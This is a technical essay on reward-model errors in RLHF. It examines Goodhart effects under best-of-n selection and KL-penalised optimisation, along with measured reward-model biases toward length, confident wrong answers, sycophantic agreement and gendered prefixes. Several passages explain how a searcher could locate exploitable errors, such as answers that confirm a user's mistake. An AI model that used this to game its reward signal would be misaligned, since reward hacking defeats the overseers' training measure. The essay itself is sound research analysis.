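By the no-free-lunch theorem, every method that sees only scores needs the same number of evaluations, on average, to find a large error. This holds even if the method's designer knows V exactly and can compute the error on each response from its score. With 100 large errors among 1,000,000 responses, finding the first takes about 9,900 evaluations on average.

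A researcher could test this by comparing a list of flattering responses with a random sample. One quick success would prove little, since blind search has about a 5% chance of finding one of the 100 errors within 500 tries. But if the flattering list succeeded within 500 tries on each of three unrelated prompts, chance would be a poor explanation, because blind search would do that only about once in 8,600 times.

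The prediction also applies to reinforcement learning, where a language model may learn from past scores to write a new kind of response. Under invariance, the errors on these responses have the same average as the errors on any other untried responses, so any increase in their average score is a real increase in quality. Errors could build up only if the language model repeated, word for word, responses that had already received inflated scores. If U rises on new responses while V stays flat, the errors are not invariant.

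### Larger errors require more tries

Under invariance, the expected largest error among n different responses depends only on n and the histogram. The largest error among a thousand different responses from a heavily optimized language model should therefore be no larger, on average, than the largest among a thousand from the original model.

How fast the largest error grows with n depends on the shape of the histogram. For normally distributed errors, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the expected maximum, in standard deviations, as

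(0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴

for n between 2 and 100 million. The table gives some values. Its last column shows the average error on the response that best-of-n would select, assuming that V is also normal, with the same variance as e and independent of it.

| Responses tried (n) | Average largest error | Average error on the highest-scoring response |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
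| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 100,000,000 | 5.7 | 4.0 |

Best-of-n picks the response with the highest sum of V and e. The response with the largest error is usually of ordinary quality, so the selected response has a smaller error than the largest available.

Going from a thousand draws to a million adds only about 1.6 standard deviations to the largest error. By Nobel's bound on the tail of the normal distribution, the chance of an error of 6 standard deviations or more is about one in a billion, so finding one takes about a billion draws.

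These figures assume normally distributed errors, which invariance does not require. If errors were normal, the chance of finding an error of 7 standard deviations among a million responses would be about 1 in 800,000. Finding one would be strong evidence against normality, but not against invariance. To refute invariance, a researcher would have to show that some identifiable group of responses contains larger errors than a random sample of the same size.

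### What selection does to true quality

Even if errors are unrelated to quality, selecting for high scores selects partly for error. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. In their simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus normal noise. Items that score very high on the measure tend to have both a high goal value and a lot of positive noise, so their goal value is predictably lower than their score. They consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure.

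Permutation-invariant errors, with V held fixed, would produce regressional Goodhart and little else. They would not produce Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal Goodhart, for example, in which selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal breaks down. That requires errors to differ systematically in that region, which permutation invariance rules out.

Regressional Goodhart makes selection less effective but doesn't lower true quality. Gao and colleagues show that when V and the error are independent and normal, each contributes to the gain in score in proportion to its variance. With equal variances, best-of-1,000 raises true quality by 2.3 standard deviations, the same as the error in the table. If the error has three times the variance of V, a quarter of the gain in score comes from V.

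Best-of-n can't do worse on average than a random choice, whatever the histogram of errors. For any placement of errors in which the worse of two responses is selected, swapping their two errors gives an equally likely placement in which the better one is selected. The better response is therefore at least as likely to be selected. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) leaves the corresponding result for independent variables as an exercise for the reader. If the average true quality of the selected response falls below that of a random response at any n, the errors are not invariant.

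How far true quality can rise depends on the tails of the error distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and a distribution in which that chance shrinks like 1/x³ is heavy-tailed.

They prove that if true quality V and the error are independent and light-tailed, and V is unbounded, the policy that best trades score against a KL penalty achieves arbitrarily high true quality as the penalty's weight goes to zero. In a second theorem, optimization means keeping only responses whose score U is above a threshold. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, average true quality rises without limit as the threshold rises.

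With heavy-tailed errors the result can be the opposite. If the error is also heavier-tailed than V by a sufficient margin, raising the threshold eventually brings the average V back to its value before any selection. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Thomas and Kwa explain the difference by comparing the ways V and the error can reach a very high sum. A normal variable that is at least 4 standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1% chance of being above 5. Because each further step is so unlikely, a high sum most likely comes from a fairly high V and a fairly high error. With heavy tails, a single huge error is more likely than two moderately large values, and a response with a huge error is of average quality.

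A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, and a policy moves a probability of 5/t onto responses whose errors exceed t. At t = 1,000,000, this raises the average score by at least 5 with a KL divergence of only about 0.00014 nats, and leaves average quality almost unchanged. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, such policies can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily low KL divergence. They add that other policies also score highly, so training may not arrive at these.

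Permutation invariance would make these policies much harder to find. In the example, only one response in 10^18 has an error above a million, and without a pattern, no method finds one faster than blind search. The policy exists, but no feasible amount of scoring would locate the responses it must produce. Best-of-n has a similar limit. For scores whose tails shrink like exp(−x^θ), *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) bounds the expected score of best-of-n by a quantity growing like (log n)^(1/θ). Even with θ = 1/2, which is heavy-tailed, going from a thousand draws to a million only quadruples the bound.

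Real responses come from a finite set and human ratings usually have a maximum, so neither errors nor quality can grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well. Gui and colleagues analyze best-of-n when V has a maximum and the errors are independent of V. With normal errors, average quality keeps rising toward the maximum as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it rises, peaks and falls back to that of a random response.

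The return can be too slow to notice. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n up to n = 512 with errors from Student's t-distribution, which has heavy tails that approach the normal distribution's as its degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality peaked and fell in every case. With 30, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. An observed decline is therefore compatible with invariance if the errors are heavy-tailed, but not if they are normal. Gao and colleagues saw declines in their experiments and reasoned that regressional Goodhart with normal noise could not be the only effect.

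### Unbiased errors can still depend on quality

Errors that average zero at every level of quality can still limit how far selection raises quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality, V, is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the errors have light tails. If the error had a variance of 4 everywhere, harder selection would keep raising V, but here V stops rising. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but direct calculation gives 1, the top of the band where errors occur. About 16% of unselected responses are better than that.

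This happens because the best responses get accurate scores. To score 10 without any error, a response needs a V of 10, which is far less likely than a V near 1 with an error near 9. Making the reward model more accurate on excellent responses therefore means that the highest scores go mostly to mediocre responses with large positive errors. The correlation between error and quality is zero in this example, so a test of the second prediction would miss the problem unless it also compared the spread of errors.

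Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* has a similar example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are unbiased, but choosing the action with the highest estimate selects one of the −$20 actions about 90% of the time.

For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when unequal spread becomes harmful. They assume that scores are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, best-of-n improves at first and then deteriorates until it almost always picks a wrong answer.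 The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With a gap of 1 between the means, n* is about 7 when the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, and about 270,000 when they are 1 and 1.2, which is far more samples than most experiments use. Invariance would make the two standard deviations equal, because all correct answers share one V and all wrong answers share another. Correct answers would then win more reliably as n increased.

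Thomas and Kwa doubt that V and the error are independent in practice. More complicated plans, for instance, are likely to vary more in value and to be harder for people to evaluate. The opposite can also happen, since a formal proof may be both excellent and easy to check. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n selection with normally distributed errors whose spread increased or decreased with quality. When the spread increased, the true quality of the selected response was highest at the largest n in all six settings. When it decreased, quality peaked and then fell as n grew in four of the six, and in the worst of these best-of-n ended up below random selection. Rank accuracy, which measures how well the scores put responses in order, was still 0.828 in one of the settings where quality fell.

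## What measured errors show

Most measurements of reward-model bias start from the score U, but invariance is a claim about the error e. If longer answers get higher scores, the reward model may overrate length, or people may like longer answers, so a correlation between a feature and the score is no evidence of patterned error. To refute invariance, a researcher has to show that the reward model gives the feature more or less weight than people do.

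The result again depends on whose judgment V is. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people tended to prefer longer responses and annotators rewarded sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). If V is what annotators pick, comparing scores with human votes detects the reward model's bias toward such features only where it exceeds the annotators' own. If V is what people would pick on reflection, questions with a known right answer are a better test, because people would presumably prefer the right answer on reflection.

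Researchers usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in the errors cancels. Suppose one response in each pair has more of some feature, and people prefer that response in a fraction h of pairs. Sometimes the errors reverse the human choice. Under invariance, with V held fixed, they do so equally often in both directions, provided people's preferences are about equally strong in both. If q is the chance of a reversal, the reward model prefers the response with the feature in a fraction

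h(1 − q) + (1 − h)q = h + q(1 − 2h)

of pairs. Under invariance q is at most 1/2, since the better of two responses is at least as likely to get the higher score. Patternless errors can therefore pull the reward model's rate from the human rate toward 50%, but not past it.

### Five features in rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared how reward models and people judge length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. They had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to add one of these features, and then rewrite that version to remove it. They paired the two rewrites so that any traces of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, they sampled 100 pairs and collected three human votes on each pair. Paid online workers voted on four of the features. Bharadwaj and colleagues voted on vagueness themselves, because those questions required knowledge of research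 on language technology. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same preference data.

Averaged over the five features, the amount of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Results differed greatly between features.

| Feature added | People preferring the altered answer | Reward models preferring it | Reward models against the majority vote | Unanimous votes |
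|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | under 44% | 14 of 89 |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% | 29 of 91 |
| Vagueness | well below the reward models' rate | about 61% | over 50% | 56 of 98 |
| List formatting | about the same as the reward models | 89.5% | 13% to 15% | 40 of 95 |
| Flattery | about 50% | near or below the human rate | 40.6% | 19 of 85 |

The last column excludes pairs with tied or fully split votes. Its counts follow from the agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report, and the 44% limit for length follows from the overall average and the rates for the other features.

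Reward-model scores alone don't show whether a preference is an error. The reward models scored the list higher in nine pairs out of ten, by far their strongest preference among the five features, but people also preferred the list. Reward models and people disagreed less about list formatting than about any of the other four features, although the scores alone would make it look like the worst bias.

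The reward models also favored flattering answers at a rate close to the human one, or slightly below it. They disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of these pairs, but these errors favored the flattering answer about as often as the other answer. This is the expected result if the errors are invariant with respect to flattery.

On length, however, people and the reward models leaned in opposite directions. People preferred the longer version in about a third of pairs, while the reward models preferred it in 60%. The reward models disagreed with the majority in less than 26% of pairs where the majority preferred the longer version, but in at least 40% of pairs where it preferred the shorter one. The sample is small and the four reward models share their training data, so it is safest to count them as one. Counted that way, errors with no pattern would produce a result this lopsided at most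 about once in a hundred experiments.

The figures for jargon are harder to interpret. Patternless errors could have raised the rate of choosing jargon from 20.9% to 47.5% if they had reversed about 46% of human choices, which would make the reward models hardly better than a coin toss. Yet on the same 100 questions, these reward models agreed with people about lists at least 85% of the time. Both results would make sense if the reward models gave jargon a steady bonus large enough to cancel people's dislike of it. Patternless errors could also explain both if people cared much more about lists than about jargon, since a strong preference is harder to reverse.

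The apparent preference for vague answers may be partly a preference for lists. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the specific answer is ordinary prose and the vague one is a list of points with headings. Other vague answers may also be lists, because GPT-4o was instructed to write a broad overview, which easily turns into a list.

### How far to trust the votes

The human votes are noisy. On length, all three voters agreed on 14 of 89 pairs, or 16%. Three voters guessing between two answers would all agree 25% of the time, or less often if they could also declare a tie, as these voters could. Agreement on flattery was only slightly higher, at 22%. A majority of three such votes is weak evidence of which of two particular answers is better, and even a perfect reward model would often contradict it, so the 39.4% is not the reward models' error rate.

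The overall preference for shorter answers is more reliable than the majority vote on any one pair. The majority chose the shorter answer in 59 of 89 pairs (66%), and coin tosses would favor the shorter answer in at least that many pairs less than once in 500 times. Noise in the votes pulls this rate toward 50%, so people's real preference for shorter answers is probably stronger than 66%.

With about 100 pairs per feature, each correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.1 from chance alone, so the individual correlations are rough. The averages are more precise because they draw on about 500 pairs. All the questions were in English, and each conversation ended after one answer.

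Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges that read both answers and picked one. These judges preferred the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%. Their preferences also differed strongly from people's on length and vagueness. So these judges overrate flattery, but the four reward models do not, at least when the flattery consists of agreeable phrasing.

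A language model wrote every answer in these pairs, and its rewrites may contain oddities that ordinary answers lack. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by taking answers unchanged from a large public collection of votes on chatbot conversations. It selected pairs in which the voter had rejected the longer answer, even though that answer had at least as much formatting as the shorter one. Five reward models agreed with the voter in 20.3%, 22.9%, 34.1%, 36.2% and 50.7% of these pairs.

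The way Liu and colleagues selected the pairs exaggerates the problem. Suppose that for every pair in the collection, 70% of people would prefer the longer answer. The other 30% of votes would go to the shorter one, and only those pairs would enter the test. A reward model that perfectly matched the majority preference would score 0% on it. Measuring length bias would also require the pairs in which the voter chose the longer answer. The test does show that on real answers, too, reward models often give a higher score to the longer or more heavily formatted answer when the voter chose the other one.

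### Every one-token answer to one question

Samples of pairs leave most of the input space untested. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) covered one small case completely. They had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2, including words in many languages, word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

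This is the setting of the no-free-lunch theorem, where X is a finite set and U is known at every point. V is unknown because nobody has asked people to rate 256,000 tokens. In some cases, though, a pattern in the errors is still visible from the scores.

The vocabularies contain several versions of many words, which differ only in capitalization or a leading space. In a reward model built on the smallest Gemma 2, five versions of "love" scored between 4.28 and 4.56, while the average token scored about −5.3. The same model gave 4.22 to both versions of "sonder", a word John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. That score is nearly 7 standard deviations above the average and above the scores for "hope" and "joy".

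Few people would rank "sonder" that high, so its score probably contains a large positive error. The version with a leading space has the same U, and no reader would give it a different V, so its score must contain almost the same error. If errors were invariant under permutation, an error on one version would be no more likely to recur on the other than on any other token. This argument assumes only that people rate the two versions alike, and does not require a precise value for V.

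Spelling sometimes makes a larger difference. In a Llama-based reward model from the same developer, "freedom" and "Freedom" scored 3.36 and 3.27, but "LOVE" scored 3.25, "Love" 2.67 and "love" 2.28. These gaps are still small compared with the distance to the average token's score, about −6.8.

Word frequency might show which words the reward model overrates, which shared errors between spellings don't. Christian and colleagues found that more frequent English words scored significantly higher in eight of the ten reward models when they asked for the "greatest" thing ever, in all ten when they asked for the "best", and in seven when they asked for the "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so they repeated the analysis while controlling for each word's emotional tone. They then found the effect in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst".

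Christian and colleagues call this overvaluation, but they had no human ratings of these answers, and people may prefer familiar words to obscure ones whatever the question. The pattern can't be explained by common words tending to name better things, because common words score higher even on opposite questions.

The human data for comparison come from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts and choose which they rank higher. The data contain 1,805,124 choices by 12,515 users about some 7,500 items, so each item appeared in about 480 choices on average. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

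Christian and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure agreement, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.29 between reward models and people, meaning they ordered about 64% of pairs the same way. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models, or about 78% of pairs.

The largest gaps between users' rankings and the reward models' fall into recognizable categories. Users ranked "Universe" first, "Gravity" seventh and "Breathing" about sixteenth, while the reward models ranked all three around 320th on average. The reward models ranked electronics, computers and several items about sex more than a thousand places lower than users did. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among users and 6,591st on average among the reward models. Christian and colleagues suggest that training a reward model to avoid harmful text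 may teach it to mark down any mention of such groups.

They identified these groups after seeing the gaps, so the caution about choosing features in advance applies. Other errors look like accidents. One of the ten reward models ranked "Sports bra" first and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first, while five ranked "Unconditional love" first. The website's users are also self-selected, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question, so some of the distance between them and the reward models is a difference between two kinds of human judgment.

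### Newer reward models and known right answers

Reward models have improved since these studies. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether the familiar biases persist in five reward models. Four were at or near the top of a standard benchmark, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The test questions have known answers, so the results don't depend on votes. The test sets are also much larger than those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, most with thousands of questions, so sampling error is small.

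The length test used school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 185 and a padded correct one of about 480. The overconfidence test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of an answer. The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model got right on its own, and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The table gives percentages, except for the fourth column, which gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

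| Reward model | Prefers short right answer to wrong one | Prefers padded right answer to wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Prefers the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

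The older model could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one of similar length, but it usually picked the right answer when that answer was padded. This is a length bias, assuming people don't prefer padded mathematics solutions. In the four newer models, padding the right answer lowered accuracy by 8 to 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers.

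It is less clear how much of the drop is error. People also dislike padding, as the votes on rewritten answers show, so an accurate reward model should score a padded answer lower than a concise one. This narrows the gap between the scores of a padded right answer and a wrong one, so random errors reverse their order more often. That explanation is unconvincing for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which chose the padded right answer over a wrong one only 56% of the time, because people who know which answer is right would rarely choose the wrong one.

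All five reward models also tended to give longer responses higher scores on a general benchmark, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. For four of them, the correlation alone would have suggested a bias toward longer responses, but they favored shorter ones when correctness was fixed. The direction of the bias may also vary with the kind of prompt. One of the reward models that Liu and colleagues tested belongs to the same Skywork series as three of these five, and it scored the longer answer higher in about 77% of the conversations they selected.

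The results on hedging are more uniform. Every model lost accuracy when the right answer began with an expression of doubt, by 22.6 points on average. When both answers were wrong and only one contained an expression of doubt, the models preferred the confident one in 19 of 20 combinations of reward model and test set. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on a set of general-knowledge questions.

Fein and colleagues assume that a wrong answer is better with a warning than without one. Most people would agree on reflection, but an annotator who doesn't know the right answer may well prefer the confident version. If V is defined by what annotators actually pick, some of this bias is part of V rather than e.

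In tests of sycophancy, the reward models favored the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, although each had picked the right one when the user expressed no opinion. Some of this is instability, since the DeBERTa model favored the right answer only 60% of the time even when the user suggested it. The other models favored correct suggestions far more often, so the suggestions did affect their scores.

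This is consistent with the earlier finding about flattery, because the two studies tested different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a flattering tone, which people favored in about half of their choices, while Fein and colleagues tested giving in on a question of fact. A reward model can match people's preferences about tone and still err badly when an answer gives in on a fact. A search for exploits would therefore do better with answers that confirm a user's mistake than with answers that praise the question.

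In another test, Fein and colleagues listed the possible answers in the question and varied the position of the correct one. The reward model still scored one response at a time. An answer's position in the list should not affect how it is judged, but Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on the mathematics problems differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct answer was listed first or last. The DeBERTa model's accuracy differed by 37 points. Skywork-Llama-8B's gap was under 4 points on two of the other three test sets and zero on the third, so the size of this bias depends heavily on the subject.

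They also report that reward models favor the writing styles of particular language models. Across 4,800 responses, a response's score correlated with how typical its wording was of a given language model. The absolute correlation averaged about 0.1, and some correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4. Chance alone would produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.014, so it can't explain these. But some language models write better answers than others, and the test did not control for answer quality. It therefore shows a pattern in U that may or may not extend to e.

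### One reward model as a single draw

A defender of invariance can accept all these measurements but object that each trained reward model is a single draw from a distribution. If that distribution is invariant, every arrangement of the model's errors is equally likely, including arrangements in which the errors correlate with length or confidence. A single reward model therefore can't prove that the distribution isn't invariant.

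Similarly, every order of a shuffled deck of cards is equally likely, including the one sorted by suit. Anyone who saw that order would doubt the shuffle, because a sorted deck is far more likely if somebody sorted it. A pattern counts against invariance to the extent that it is rare among all possible placements of the errors and likely under a rival hypothesis stated beforehand. Long before these tests, researchers suspected that errors were related to length, flattery and confidence.

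A pattern across only four responses, as in the bread example, means little, but the chance of a pattern arising at random shrinks quickly as the number of responses grows. On one set of 7,468 mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a hedged wrong answer to a confident wrong one only 0.7% of the time. If people think the hedged version is at least as good, invariance gives it at least an even chance in every pair. If the errors on different questions are also shuffled separately, the chance that the hedged version wins no more than once in even 100 pairs is at most about 1 in 10^28.

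That number depends on the assumption about hedging. The length comparison, which is the one that relies on actual votes, gives odds of about a hundred to one. This is suggestive but would not persuade someone with good reason to believe in invariance.

Errors that recur across separately trained reward models are stronger evidence against invariance, because the objection treats each model as an independent draw from an invariant distribution. Such draws would put errors in unrelated places, so one model's mistakes would not help predict another's.

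The EloEverything rankings offer a rough test, assuming they come from normal variables. The average tau of 0.29 between reward models and people then corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.44. Two reward models whose errors are independent of V and of each other should have a correlation of 0.44², or about 0.19, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.12. Christian and colleagues observed a tau of 0.55 between reward models, which would require a correlation of about 0.7 between the models' errors.

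The weak point is using the website's rankings as V. With about 480 choices per item, the rankings contain only modest random noise, but the website's users answered a different question from preference annotators. If the users' rankings correlate at only about 0.5 with the judgment that the reward models imitate, the errors could be independent after all.

Comparing two reward models avoids the need to measure V. If both imitate the same human judgment on the same scale, subtracting one score from the other cancels V and leaves only the difference between their errors. A feature that predicts this difference must predict the errors of at least one of the models.

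Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used 54 versions of a question about the greatest or worst thing ever to compare how reward models rank words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends". When the question was positive, Llama-based models ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked the relationship words lower. When it was negative, both differences reversed. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Llama-based models had 2.3 achievement words on average and the Gemma-based models had none.

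Ranks can also shift when one group of models is noisier than the other, but independent noise would scatter the favorites within each group. It would also not explain why the difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. People's preferences were the same for both families in that experiment, so the difference must lie in the errors.

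*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a recurring pattern of errors that followed the training data. The study put "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of an answer, or left it unchanged, and compared the scores of the otherwise identical texts. One reward model trained on votes from a legal-advice forum scored the version with "I am a woman." higher than the unchanged one 98.8% of the time. Adding that phrase to the worse of two answers lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points.

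They trained reward models from several different language models on data from four such forums. The language models preferred different phrases before training. After training, all six that had learned the task well preferred the woman's version to both alternatives. If each model's favorite were an independent random choice among the three versions, all six would agree about once in 243 times. These reward models, unlike the usual kind, read two answers together, and nobody collected human votes on the altered texts. Still, there is no obvious reason why legal advice should improve when its author mentions being a woman.

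Someone could still object that the training data is the single draw. Reward models that learn from the same data pick up the same accidental patterns, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested share a dataset, and three of the five that Fein and colleagues tested share a training pipeline. Kumar and colleagues also found that the preference changed with the data. Reward models trained on a dataset of machine-written answers preferred the version without any phrase.

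The penalty for hedging is harder to explain as an accident of one dataset, since it appeared in reward models from three developers, including one model several years older than the rest. Even when errors do come from shared data, someone searching for errors can find them in one reward model and then look for them in other models trained on that data.

A bias counts against invariance even if its direction varies between reward models. Suppose half of all reward models overrated length and the other half underrated it by the same amount. The average correlation between length and error would be zero, as invariance predicts, but individual correlations would be much further from zero than the 1/√(N − 1) typical of shuffled errors. A searcher who didn't know the direction could find it by scoring a few short and long answers of similar quality, then search among answers of the length the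 reward model favored.

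## Why training produces patterned errors

A reward model would make patterned errors even if its annotators had no shared taste for length, confidence or lists, and their only mistakes were random and independent across comparisons. Training on each label changes the scores of many responses, so a mistake about one long answer also shifts the scores of other long answers.

### From random slips to shared errors

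If errors are permutation-invariant, every response must have the same average error and the same variance. Every pair of responses must also have the same covariance, which is the average product of the two errors, each measured from its own mean. These averages are over the reward models that one training procedure would produce from different samples of labels.

Take a reward model with the score U(x) = ŵ·f(x), where f(x) lists the features of response x and ŵ lists the learned weights. If true judgment is V(x) = w·f(x), the error is

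e(x) = (ŵ − w)·f(x).

Let C be the covariance matrix of the learned weights. The covariance of the errors on x and x′ is f(x)ᵀ C f(x′), which depends on the features of both responses. Human judgment usually has a part that the features can't express, which adds a further error that this argument does not cover.

The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores cancels when one error is subtracted from another, so differences give a cleaner test. Under invariance, e(x) − e(x′) has the same variance for every pair. In the linear model, that variance is (f(x) − f(x′))ᵀ C (f(x) − f(x′)), which behaves like a squared distance between the two responses. Invariance therefore requires all responses to be equally far apart. This is possible for at most two points on a line, three in a plane, and d + 1 in d dimensions. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so errors that differ between responses can be invariant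 on at most 4,097 of the about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens.

Because the errors depend on the same 4,096 features, anyone who knows the errors on 4,096 responses with sufficiently varied features can solve for ŵ − w and calculate the error on every other response.

### A straight line through five responses

The smallest useful example has one feature, length. Five responses have lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, in hundreds of words. Each gets a rating equal to its true quality plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. True quality is a linear function of length, and the reward model is the least-squares line fitted to the five ratings.

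Least squares finds the slope by multiplying the ratings by −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and adding the results. The error in the slope, b, is therefore the same weighted sum of the five noise values. Let a be their plain average. The error at length x is

e(x) = a + b(x − 3).

The variance of a is 1/5, and the variance of b is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.1. The two are uncorrelated because the slope weights sum to zero. The error at length x therefore has variance 0.2 + 0.1(x − 3)², and the errors at lengths x and y have covariance 0.2 + 0.1(x − 3)(y − 3). The last column of the table uses the invented noise values 1, −1, 0, 0.5 and 1.5.

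| Length | Standard deviation of error | Correlation with error at length 20 | Error in one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | −0.77 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.99 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 5.39 | 1 | 4.65 |
| 21 | 5.71 | 0.99999 | 4.90 |

The typical error at length 20 is 12 times the one at length 3. If the errors were invariant, every number in the second column would be the same. The error at length 20 is also almost perfectly correlated with the error at length 21 but hardly correlated with the error at length 3. Under invariance, every number in the third column would be the same except the one for length 20 itself. In the example, someone who measures the errors at lengths 20 and 21 can find the slope of 0.25 and calculate the error at any length.

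Averaged over many sets of ratings, the error is zero at every length, so the procedure favors neither long nor short responses. But each fitted line has its own slope error. About half of the lines increasingly overrate longer responses, and the rest increasingly underrate them. Checking one very long response usually shows which way a line errs.

More labels don't remove the pattern. With 100 ratings at each length instead of one, every standard deviation falls to a tenth of its value, but every correlation stays the same.

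### Learning from comparisons

Reward models usually learn from choices between two responses, and the result has the same form. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyzes a linear reward on fixed features. It assumes that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so their mistakes are random by construction. As the number of comparisons n grows, the errors in the learned weights approach a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance I⁻¹/n. For pairs, I is the average of p(1 − p)ddᵀ, where d is the difference in features between the two responses and p is the chance that the annotator picks the first. The errors on two responses x and x′, with features f(x) and f(x′), therefore have covariance f(x)ᵀ I⁻¹ f(x′)/n.

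A comparison reduces the error only in the direction of the difference between its two responses. If annotators never see a long answer beside a short one, their choices do not reduce the error in the weight for length. Comparisons with a predictable winner also contribute little, because p(1 − p) approaches zero as p, the probability that the annotator picks a given response, approaches 0 or 1.

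Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which poor coverage causes picking the highest-scoring response to lose at least 0.1 of true reward on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. With a method that lowers the scores of poorly covered responses, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a Bayesian version, in which the learned weights have a normal distribution that expresses what the data leave uncertain. The uncertainty in how far a response's score lies above the average for its prompt depends on how the response's features differ from the average features, and on how well the comparisons cover that difference. Under permutation invariance, this uncertainty would be the same for every response to the prompt.

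### What carries over to neural networks

Developers often train many layers of a reward model, not just the last, so the features change during training and the linear calculation becomes an approximation. Counting the model's possible settings gives an exact limit. A reward model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2^(1.28 × 10^11) possible settings and so, with V held fixed, at most that many possible error functions. Under invariance, every reshuffling of a possible error function must also be possible. If all but k of the 10^470 responses share one error value, the error function has at least about 10^(470k)/k! reshufflings, which exceeds the number of settings once k passes about 80 million. Exact invariance would therefore require the reward model to be wrong by exactly the same amount on all but about 80 million of the 10^470 responses.

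Errors could defeat a search without being exactly invariant under permutation. A short computer program can generate numbers that pass every practical test of randomness, and a neural network could in principle do the same. This defense of invariance fails if training rarely produces such functions.

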